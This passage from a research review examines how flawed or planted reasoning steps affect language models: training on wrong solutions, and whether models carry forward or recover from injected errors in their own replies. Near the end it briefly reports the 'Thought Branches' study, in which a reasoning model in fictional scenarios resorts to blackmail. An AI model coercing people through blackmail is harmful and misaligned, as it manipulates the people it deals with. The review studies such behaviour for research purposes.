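Setlur and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by giving both models the same wrong prefix and comparing how often each recovered. They do not report this comparison for the model trained on planted steps, or a control with harmless sentences inserted instead. Training on preferences between individual steps later raised this model's accuracy by more than 6 points, so the damage was at least partly reversible.

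The paper's examples of naturally occurring spurious steps look much like the planted ones. In one, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet and has half the money. The solution states that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, then ignores this and correctly works with 50. In another, the number of pies that Emily ate changes from 8 to 5 and back to 8. A third invents a conversion between cups and teaspoons to justify a figure of 8 that happens to be right. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how often a solution with a correct answer carries an error forward. But they fit the expectation that the errors that get past an answer check are mostly ones that a later step drops.

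### Errors that stay local and errors that spread

Havrilla and Iyer had more control over what follows an error, because a program wrote all of their solutions. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 calculation traces and tested it on 1,000 new problems. The tasks were the four arithmetic operations and finding the median of a list. When trained on traces without errors, the model solved every addition problem, 97% of the median problems and 91% of the multiplication problems.

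Static noise, which changes digits after the program has finished, had little effect on addition. The model still learned addition perfectly when every training solution contained noise and 70% of the digits were wrong, and it failed only when 90% were wrong. Noise affected median finding more, but 25% wrong digits made almost no difference. At higher noise levels, the model could still pick out the middle number of a list, but it often failed on lists of even length, where it had to average two numbers.

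Dynamic noise, which changes values while the program runs, did much more damage. When it changed more than 50% of new values, the model failed on every task. In median finding, changing 30% of them was enough to make division by two unreliable, and the model no longer reliably used it in the right places.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. A single dynamic change alters everything the program later computes from it, so a dynamic noise level of 50% leaves far more than half of the text wrong. Still, the difference from static noise is large, and it has at least two explanations.

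Havrilla and Iyer themselves give the explanation described above, that a model can draw on several earlier steps at once. They also note that a model can learn a step-by-step procedure from very few examples; 1,000 clean traces were enough for addition.

The other explanation is that random errors average out. If 70% of digits are changed, each to one of the other nine with equal probability, the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit just under 8%. A model that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely digit will produce a clean solution. At 90%, each of the ten digits appears 10% of the time, so the right digit no longer stands out. Addition also failed at this error rate. This calculation is not from the paper and leaves out the noise in the prefix, but it suggests that we can explain much of the tolerance without assuming that the model checks its work.

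Two other results fit the averaging explanation. When Havrilla and Iyer removed the steps and trained the model on noisy answers alone, its accuracy on addition fell linearly to zero as the share of noisy examples rose. Whole answers give the model much less to average over than small steps, which recur many thousands of times across a dataset. Havrilla and Iyer also tested GPT-4 without training it, by putting six worked solutions in its prompt. Its accuracy on addition was 92% when all six were clean and fell to zero as more of them became noisy, because six examples are too few for the errors to cancel out.

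Havrilla and Iyer's experiment shows that solutions with spreading errors are bad training data, but not that the trained models followed wrong steps more often. Even if dynamic noise teaches a model to carry errors forward, that habit alone would not explain the collapse in accuracy, because a model that always follows the written value can still solve new problems if it writes correct values itself. A step that the program computes from a wrong number is also, taken alone, a valid example of how to compute that step. Havrilla and Iyer mention that dynamic noise can also do damage by making a trace much longer or by changing the form of the whole calculation.

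Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted errors that spread to later steps in solutions to ordinary word problems. To make the errors realistic, they first collected 601 solutions with wrong answers from OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and sorted the mistakes by hand. Six types covered 93.5% of the solutions: arithmetic slips, invented numbers, wrong operators, numbers used in the wrong place, unnecessary operations and missing operations. They also observed that early errors usually carried through to the end of the solution, but they read only solutions with wrong answers, so they would have missed errors that the model corrected or dropped.

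A program then planted one of these errors in the first or last equation of each GSM8K training solution and recalculated whatever depended on it. In one problem, the correct solution computes 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18. An arithmetic error in the first equation changes the 12 to 10.41722 and the final answer to 15.626. Some training sets kept both the wrong steps and the wrong answer, others paired the wrong steps with the correct answer, and a third group paired correct steps with a wrong answer. Combining these variations with ten levels of corruption, from 10% to 100%, produced 360 corrupted training sets, in addition to a clean one.

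Models did worse as more of their training solutions contained errors. On average, the share of problems they solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. The original model solved 22% in a single attempt, so training on fully corrupted data was on average worse than no training. The model trained on the worst set solved almost nothing. The averages combine all error types and three pairings of steps with answers, so they don't show how much of the fall came from errors that spread.

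Misra and colleagues then trained every model further by RL on the uncorrupted GSM8K questions. Accuracy returned to about 60% whichever solutions the model had first learned from, and the worst result was only 1.8 points below the model that started from clean solutions. RL after SFT on just eight nonsense examples, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3%, compared with 35% for RL alone. In this setting SFT seems to have taught mainly the format of a solution, and RL then taught the model to solve the problems. These accuracies don't show whether the retrained models still follow a wrong step when one appears in the prefix.

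Small amounts of local error seem to matter little in larger models too. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the reasoning steps in training data for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy varied a little but showed no clear downward trend, including on problems with more steps than those in training.

### Solutions that are wrong from start to finish

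Chandra and colleagues tested whether developers are right to throw away solutions with wrong answers. They sampled 64 solutions per training problem from Gemma-2-27B and built one dataset from solutions with correct answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. They fine-tuned smaller models on each dataset and compared them with models trained on human-written solutions, which were all correct.

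They also prompted Gemma-2-27B to write solutions with invented formulas and incorrect reasoning at every step, and they replaced any solution that still reached the right answer. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons. The right answer is 3, but the flawed solution divides 24 by 32, multiplies the result by the square root of 24 and then by 4, and divides by the cube root of 4 to get 9.26 lemons.

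They mixed these solutions into the correct-answer dataset in different proportions and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. The last column shows the average training loss at the start of fine-tuning. A lower loss means the solutions were closer to what the model would have written before fine-tuning.

| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH500 | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |
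| Model-written, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% wholly flawed, the rest with correct answers | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Solutions with wrong answers were slightly better training data than correct human solutions. The gap was small, about ten of the 500 test problems, but it remained when Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. The averages were 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong answers and 22.3% for correct answers. The human dataset was also the largest, so a lack of data can't explain why it did worst.

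On GSM8K, models trained on wrong answers did as well as those trained on correct ones. Gemma-2-2B solved 29% of the problems after training on human solutions, 38% after training on model-written solutions with correct answers and 40% after training on those with wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 39%, 58% and 59%. With 1,319 test problems, the differences between correct and wrong answers are too small to mean much. Each dataset had 594 examples, because Gemma-2-27B produced usable wrong answers for only that many problems. The correct-answer set was a random sample of all the problems, so the wrong-answer set probably contained harder ones, which may have offset some of the harm from its errors.

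Wrong-answer solutions can help because most of their content is usually right. In one GSM8K example, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, and half the sugar in one bag spills. The solution correctly finds 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 kilos left in the torn bag. It goes wrong only in the last step, where it counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each untouched bag and gets a total of 12 instead of 21. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer solutions from each of two models and found only minor problems in six from one model and seven from the other.

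*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found a similar result in a larger check. It sampled 10,000 wrong-answer solutions from each of its datasets and had two Qwen models judge the intermediate reasoning. One judged 91% supportive and the other 82%. It also checked 200 labels from each model and found 3 mistakes by the first and 15 by the second. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly reports that SFT on unedited wrong-answer solutions improves performance outside the training domain.

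But correct answers sometimes matter a great deal. In the Countdown task, a model must combine three or four given numbers into an equation that equals a target. Models trained on solutions that hit the target solved 34% to 38% of new problems, compared with 16% to 21% for models trained on solutions that missed it. The final equation in every wrong solution still followed the rules of the game. Correct answers may matter more in Countdown than in word problems because nearly all of the difficulty is in finding the right combination, which a solution that misses the target doesn't contain. A word-problem solution with an error in its last line still contains most of the method.

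Developers still have reason to filter solutions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that low-quality solutions broadly hurt generalization, while long, verified solutions consistently improved it. Performance on other subjects also fell early in training and recovered later, so a comparison that stops after a short run can be misleading about a dataset's value.

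### Why the results differ

A model can learn addition perfectly when 70% of the digits in every solution are wrong, but a few inserted steps made RFT hurt performance. Three differences between the experiments could explain these seemingly conflicting results: how much of the data was wrong, how close the solutions were to the model's own style, and what kind of errors they contained.

| Experiment | What later steps do with the error | Effect on accuracy |
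|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues: harmful steps from the model's own failed attempts | Drop it | Below the SFT model |
| Havrilla and Iyer: static noise | Drop it | None in addition with 70% of digits wrong |
| Havrilla and Iyer: dynamic noise | Carry it forward | Failure on every task above 50% |
| Misra and colleagues: realistic errors in one equation | Carry it forward in most training sets | Average falls from 43.6% to 13.8% |
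| Chandra and colleagues: wholly flawed solutions | Carry it forward and add more | Falls from 23% to 8% |

The amount of flawed data clearly matters within each experiment. Gemma-2-2B solved 23% of the problems after training on model-written solutions with correct answers. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed, accuracy was 5 points lower, a third of the 15 points lost when all of them were. The decline looks fairly even, with no safe level of flawed data. Chandra and colleagues write that models tolerate moderate errors, because training with 25% flawed solutions gave about the same accuracy as training on human-written ones, but the model-written solutions are the fairer comparison. Part of the decline may reflect the loss of good examples, since each flawed solution replaced a better one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the problems before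 any fine-tuning and only 8% after training on flawed solutions alone.

The amount of flawed data doesn't explain the differences between experiments. Static noise in every solution left addition intact, whereas a minority of flawed solutions lowered accuracy on MATH500. Some spurious patterns also do little harm at any level. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted surface patterns instead of wrong steps, such as a word like "number" that always appeared in the preferred solutions to mathematics problems. As the share of such data rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy on mathematics mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a model can learn to write "number" more often and still calculate correctly.

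Chandra and colleagues emphasise closeness to the model's own style as the explanation. This may well explain why human-written solutions did poorly, since their starting loss was much higher than that of any model-written dataset. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the logic. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 34% that Gemma-2-9B reached with model-written solutions.

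However, the paraphrases were barely closer to the model by the researchers' own measure. The base model's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873. This 3% drop seems small for a gain of this size, so the rewriting may have helped in other ways, such as by making steps more explicit. In the printed sample, the paraphrase names the formula for the area of a circle, which the human solution uses without stating.

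Closeness can't explain the differences in accuracy among the model-written datasets. Their starting losses were all between 0.55 and 0.59, but accuracy ranged from 8% to 23%. The dataset that was wrong throughout was nearly as familiar to the model as the one with correct answers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares models trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and reports that the solutions with the lower training loss led to worse generalization. A familiar style seems to make solutions easier to learn from, whether the model learns right or wrong reasoning from them.

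Whether later steps drop an error or carry it forward explains a good part of the pattern in the table, but Setlur and colleagues' result is an exception. Later steps in their solutions dropped the planted errors, yet training on the solutions still did harm. The type of error probably explains this. The planted errors were mistakes the model already tended to make, so training reinforced them. The random digits in static noise push the model in every direction, and their effects largely cancel out.

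If this is right, experiments with random errors will tend to understate the harm from flawed solutions that pass an answer check in practice, because the errors in those solutions come from a model and are likely to recur. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem, that models that learned to correct planted errors did not reliably correct their own.

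### Measuring dependence directly

Test accuracy combines two things that we need to keep apart here. Suppose a model writes a wrong step in a share w of problems, recovers from it in a share R of those cases and otherwise always succeeds. Its accuracy is then

1 − w(1 − R).

You can't tell from test accuracy alone how much a model depends on its wrong steps. A model that makes a mistake in 20% of problems and never recovers solves 80% of them. A model that makes a mistake in 40% and recovers half the time also solves 80%. If training on planted errors lowers accuracy, the model may be making more mistakes, recovering from a smaller share of them, or both.

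To measure the dependence, researchers have to change a step themselves and see what the model does next, as Jia and Mu did with models that were already trained. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, combined this test with control over the training data. Their models were tiny transformers with three layers, trained from scratch on two million lines of arithmetic of the form

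a × b − c → d − c → answer.

All arithmetic was modulo 97, so each result was the remainder after division by 97. For example, a correct line reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. With probability ε₂, the researchers replaced the 18 in the middle step with a random number but left the final answer at 96, so the error did not carry through to it. With a separate probability ε₁, they also changed one of the factors in the question, so the question itself was sometimes unreliable.

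After training, the researchers let each model write its own middle step, replaced the number in that step with a random one, and had the model continue to the answer. If the answer changed, the model was using the written step, and if not, it was computing the answer from the question.

Models trained on clean data almost always followed the replacement number, even though learning to compute the answer directly from the question would have fit that data equally well. Small amounts of noise in the middle step made little difference, but beyond a certain threshold the models largely stopped using the written step.

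The toy calculation predicts a switch of this kind. When the solutions drop every error, following the written step fails at a rate of about ε₂, and recomputing from the question fails at a rate of at least ε₁. Recomputing should therefore fail less often only once the middle step is less reliable than the question. In the experiment, the threshold depended on ε₁ but was higher than it, so the models kept following the step at some error rates where the training loss alone would favour recomputing.

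Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to a preference for simple rules. Computing the answer takes one operation from the middle step and two from the question. When they made the questions harder by adding a third operation, the models relied more on the written step. The same preference could plausibly make a language model copy a long intermediate result that it would have trouble recomputing.

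The amount of training also mattered. With moderate noise, a model first learned the format of the lines and then learned to follow the written step. Later it began to alternate between following the step and skipping it, and its uncertainty about the answer rose temporarily. Finally, it skipped the step altogether. Two models trained on the same flawed data could therefore differ in how much they follow a wrong step only because one trained for longer.

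These results complicate the idea that models learn to follow wrong steps from flawed solutions. The models learned to follow the written step from clean solutions, and learned not to when the training data contained enough dropped errors. This is compatible with the findings of Setlur and colleagues, whose model saw the same few thousand problems repeatedly and could have memorised particular wrong steps, which wasn't possible with two million lines of random numbers. However, a fall in accuracy after training on spurious steps should not count as evidence that a model depends on them more.

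Ignoring the written step also has a drawback. Above the threshold, the models often wrote a wrong middle step but still gave the correct answer, so their written steps were as uninformative as those of Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K.

The experiment tests only half of the prediction, because the final answer never followed from the wrong number. If it had, the training loss would have rewarded models for using the written step even when it was wrong. Misra and colleagues' training sets would be good for testing this in real word problems. Some carry a planted error through to a wrong answer, and others put the right answer after the same wrong steps. Changing a step in the prefix would show whether models trained on the first group follow the changed step more often than models trained on the second.

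## Tests that make a model continue from a wrong step

To test whether their tiny arithmetic models used a written number, Wang, Alazali and Zhong changed the number and checked whether the answer changed too. Researchers can run the same test on any finished language model whose reply they can edit, without knowing its training data.

### The procedure

Jia and Mu set out the procedure clearly. In the pen problem, it would go as follows.

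1. Ask the model the question, and keep the question only if the model reaches the right answer in at least three steps.
2. Alter one step of the solution, for instance by changing 84 to 82.
3. Delete everything after the altered step.
4. Put the shortened solution back at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue.
5. Check the final answer and classify the continuation as carrying forward, silent bypass or correction.

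Starting from questions the model can solve makes it less likely that a wrong answer only reflects a lack of ability. The test leaves out the later steps because they were calculated from 84 and would reveal the correct number. The solution goes in the model's own reply because a new turn would encourage the model to solve the question from scratch.

The first step also skews the sample. Gemma-2-9B answered 86.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly but only 57.9% of those in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so a much larger share of the BBH questions drops out. The model may also have got some of the remaining ones right by luck, and almost any disturbance could change those answers.

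### Recovery, copying and the need for a control

The recovery rate is the share of continuations from a wrong prefix that end in the correct answer, so it counts both silent bypass and correction. The copying rate is the share of continuations in which the injected value, here 82, appears again. Both rates are hard to interpret without a control, in which the researchers cut the same solution at the same place but alter nothing.

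Recovery needs a control because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so even an untouched prefix can lead to a wrong answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that correct answers recur more often than wrong ones when a model regenerates a solution from a prefix, but this is only a tendency. If R₀ is the accuracy from the untouched prefix and R₁ the accuracy from the altered one, the alteration costs

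R₀ − R₁,

not 1 − R₁. In one experiment described below, R₁ was 37.0%, which looks like a loss of 63 points. But R₀ was only 71.4%, so the alteration cost about 34 points.

Jia and Mu had their models always pick the most probable token, so their control, an untouched prefix, is guaranteed to reproduce the original solution. A harmless rewording would be a more informative control here, because it would show how often rewording alone changes the answer.

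The copying rate needs a control because numbers reappear by coincidence. Jia and Mu measured a similar rate. They took the tokens found only in the altered version of a step and calculated the share that reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, this share was 37.6% when the model carried the error forward and 27.4% even when the model silently bypassed it. The shares were 3.8% and 1.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and university subjects, and 1.7% and 0.8% on BBH. The share was higher on all three tests when the model carried the error forward, which suggests that models use the injected content in those cases. But a raw copying rate would be very misleading for numbers.

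A model can also copy a wrong number without using it, as when it writes "14 × 6 is 84, not 82." It's safer to check whether the final answer follows from the error. In the pen problem, a final answer of 72 suggests that the model used the 82, whereas 60 suggests that something else went wrong.

Phan and colleagues use a different control to check whether a model that recovers used the trace at all. They hide the question, so the model has to answer from the corrupted trace alone. If it still gets the right answer, it must have repaired the error using the rest of the trace. If it fails, its earlier recovery probably relied on the question.

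### Altered openings

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, planted an error in each opening, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping an operator or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". Each model then continued its own altered opening. In a second version of the test, all seven models continued the same altered openings, which another model had written.

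In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered opening used 1.5 instead and gave an overtime rate of $15. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2 and recalculated the rate as $12.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | GSM8K, from scratch | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, shared opening altered | MATH-500, from scratch | MATH-500, own opening altered | MATH-500, shared opening altered |
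|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

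Silver and colleagues conclude that even models without reasoning training can correct themselves within a single reply. That conclusion is fair for the two models with 70 billion parameters or more, but the three smallest models mostly failed on easy problems. R1's performance dropped very little.

Who had written the opening made little difference for most models. QwQ was the exception, solving 66.4% of GSM8K problems from its own altered openings but only 24.0% from the shared ones. Silver and colleagues read QwQ's continuations and found that whether it began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the opening.

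They compared these results with solving from scratch, not with continuing an unaltered opening, so the figures for the shared openings may partly reflect the difficulty of continuing another model's text. They also ran the models through commercial services and could not be certain that every service continued the pre-written reply. If a service started a new reply instead, its model would appear to recover better than it did.

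### A correct solution with the wrong answer

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* includes a control in which the first step is correct. The researchers used questions from AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, that a model had answered correctly in some but not all of 64 attempts. They took the summary the model wrote after a successful reasoning trace, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. For the wrong version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They added "Alternatively" to both versions and let the model continue.

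R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct version and 28.5% from the wrong one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

The change is small, but it isn't much like an ordinary mistake in a first step, because the altered text is nearly a complete solution and almost everything the model might check is right except the result. The accuracy gap between the two versions also combines the help the correct version gives by supplying most of the solution with any harm the wrong version may do. Since the models often failed these questions from scratch, an accuracy of 28.5% could be close to what they would achieve with no first step on some of these questions.

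The same researchers' benchmark, LaBoR, pairs 53 competition questions with wrong first steps that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote. It compares each model's score on these pairs with its score when it sees only the question. The drops were much smaller on this benchmark. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none.

These drops are hard to interpret because LaBoR includes only first steps from which neither of two R1 distills reached the right answer. This selects errors that are hard to recover from, but also questions that are hard from any starting point. The best model solved only 47.2% of the questions, and a model that rarely solves them has little accuracy to lose.

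### Task difficulty and the kind of change

Jia and Mu ran their test on three models. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an operator. On MMLU and BBH they changed the wording, for example by confidently claiming that a wrong option is correct or by reversing a conclusion. The table shows how often each model carried the error forward.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
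| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The BBH figures are probably too high, because the automatic labels sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong when it was a word or an option letter. In a small random sample of Gemma's continuations, human annotators found carrying forward in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% by the automatic labels. The annotators' BBH figure was still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU and the 0% on GSM8K.

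The kind of change differed between the datasets, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations on Gemma. The model carried the change forward in 6.5% of cases when they changed wording on GSM8K, and in 64.5% when they changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BBH. In a regression, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of change for 0.8%.

The regression seems to understate how much the kind of change matters. On the same arithmetic task, changes in wording were carried forward only 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less than numerical changes. The task alone made up the top level of the difficulty scale, and that level included only numerical changes, so the regression could not separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of difficulty there.

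The results within MMLU are better evidence for the role of difficulty. The format and the alterations were the same for every subject, yet Gemma carried errors forward in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The size of the error seems to matter much less. On the hard arithmetic task, adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it and adding 3.

R1-Distill's low rates are also hard to compare with the others. Jia and Mu altered the steps that this model wrote after its reasoning block, not the reasoning itself. If the block stayed in the prefix, the model could reuse the right answer it had already worked out there.

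### Interruptions in the reasoning of reasoning models

Von Recum and colleagues had nine reasoning models solve the same problems, cut each reasoning trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes to the reasoning. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a model as robust if at least five were correct.

| Kind of change | What the researchers did |
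|---|---|
| Harmless | Added a correct step from another model, or paraphrased the whole trace so far |
| Noise | Inserted random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Adversarial | Added an incorrect step, an invented fact or the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic |

The models recovered from nearly all the inserted errors. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes it 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the problem. The two strongest models solved more than 99% of problems even when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with reasoning between them.

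The harmless changes serve as a control. One of them, paraphrasing the trace, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the wrong steps. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that this is because the paraphrase removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces express doubt, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. After the other changes, expressions of doubt became much more frequent, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences.

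The control is also needed to interpret how much longer traces become after an incorrect step. An incorrect step made the traces of eight models 9% to 32% longer. It made those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus 390% longer, but a correct step from another model made them 404% longer, so the increase doesn't show that the model was working to recover from the error.

The high recovery rates may overstate how well the models recover from errors, for two reasons. First, the test included only problems that all nine models had solved, and one of those models has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the problems were easy for most of them. Second, some of the planted steps, which another model wrote to be incorrect, may actually be correct. The printed example for the two-digit problem sets the new number equal to both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the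 problem. A model that continues successfully from a correct step hasn't recovered from an error, though one example doesn't tell us how common such cases are.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much worse recovery in R1 distills with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of unhelpful text: rambling without content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly different version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. They first showed a model each text and asked whether it was helpful, wording the question to fit the kind of flaw. Then they put the same text at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

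The larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but often failed to recover from it. In the worst case across all tests, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. When the text was only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short texts. In 28, the model continued in the manner of the unrelated text. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check a detail of the reasoning it was following, not whether it was answering the right question.

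Wrong solutions are closer to the subject of this report, and the gap between recognising them and recovering from them is smaller. The models were bad at recognising that these solutions were wrong, even for questions they could usually answer, so they may have continued from them because they didn't see the mistake.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the text. When the text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about a different version of the question, this raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but still to at most about half its normal level. Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

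### Why recovery ranges from about 10% to nearly 100%

Two results for Google's Gemma 2 models on GSM8K are hard to reconcile. The 9-billion-parameter model carried forward the errors Jia and Mu introduced in 3.9% of cases, but the 27-billion-parameter model solved only 12.1% of problems when it continued from openings of its own solutions that Silver and colleagues had altered.

The kinds of error used probably explain part of the difference between the two tests. Operator swaps made up 78% of Jia and Mu's changes on GSM8K. A swap that turns 14 × 6 = 84 into 14 + 6 = 84 leaves the correct result in place, so a model can use the altered step and still be right. Gemma carried forward 2.6% of operator swaps and 8.6% of changed numbers. Silver and colleagues let a strong model choose where and how to damage the opening, and it may have picked errors that mattered more for the answer. But even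 8.6% is far below the failure rate of nearly 90% in their test, so the choice of errors may not explain the whole difference.

Some planted errors also look like the end of the solution. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident statement of a wrong answer into GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases. They counted this as carrying the error forward, although they note that the model had merely accepted the answer and stopped. This is little evidence of how the model would treat a wrong intermediate step.

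The tests by von Recum and Yang and their colleagues differ mainly in what comes before the inserted text. In von Recum's test, the model had already written at least a tenth of a correct trace, so it could return to its earlier reasoning. In Yang's, the inserted text came first, and only the question conflicted with it. Von Recum and colleagues argue that replacing the start of a trace is more like an attack through the prompt, because it doesn't use the model's own reasoning.

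This also helps explain the results on position. When a single error is planted later, more correct text comes before it. Gemma carried errors forward in 33.5% of cases when Jia and Mu altered a step a quarter of the way through, and in 22.5% when the altered step was three quarters of the way through. A later error also has fewer remaining steps to affect. The share of errors carried forward was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more.

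In a model's own failed solution, a longer prefix usually contains more wrong text. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B traces on 2026 AIME problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they plotted, the success rate was high for short prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The sharp drop suggests that a specific part of the trace commits the model to failure.

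However, the drop may not always mark a wrong step. Jeon and colleagues kept each prefix and its continuation within the original length limit, so a longer prefix left the model less room to finish. In their detailed example, the model gets stuck in repeated checking, and a trace like that can fail by reaching the length limit.

The effect of difficulty is less clear than Jia and Mu's results suggest. In Silver's test, models kept more of their normal accuracy on the harder dataset. Command R7B, for example, kept 12% on GSM8K and 31% on MATH-500. This may be because 100 tokens cover much of a grade-school solution but only the beginning of a competition solution, when little of the work depends on the altered number. Studies can therefore easily confuse the effects of difficulty and the error's position unless they vary the two separately.

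Robustness depends heavily on which model continues the trace. Von Recum and colleagues altered traces 30% of the way through, then had a different model continue them. When QwQ-32B took over traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill, it was robust on 97.1% of problems, compared with 65.3% for the small model on its own traces. When the small model took over from QwQ, it reached only 67.1%, so the stronger model's start helped it very little. These tests don't separate the effects of model size and training, which the next section discusses.

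### What planted errors can show about a model's own mistakes

Planted errors are useful because they can separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, as in Tsui's comparison of the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model succeeds in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

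The comparison changes both who made the error and where it appears. An error in the user's message comes just before a new reply, in which the model can start again, whereas the model has to deal with an error in its own reply while still writing it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors.

The results were quite different when Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So models could have caught some of these mistakes earlier, but for the large majority we can't tell whether they lacked the knowledge or again failed to use it. The blind spot for planted errors therefore doesn't mean that models could fix two thirds of their own mistakes by checking them properly.

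Silver and colleagues warn that their alterations are probably unlike anything the tested model would write, which may make them easier to spot. They suggest inserting wrong steps that the model would be likely to write, which requires access to its token probabilities.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison in *Thought Branches*, using fictional scenarios where a reasoning model may resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage it, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. The researchers also sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself at that point and inserted those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

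If the same holds for calculations, a test that plants an 82 will underestimate how strongly a model follows an 82 it generated itself. This is uncertain because a decision about blackmail has no correct value for the model to recompute.

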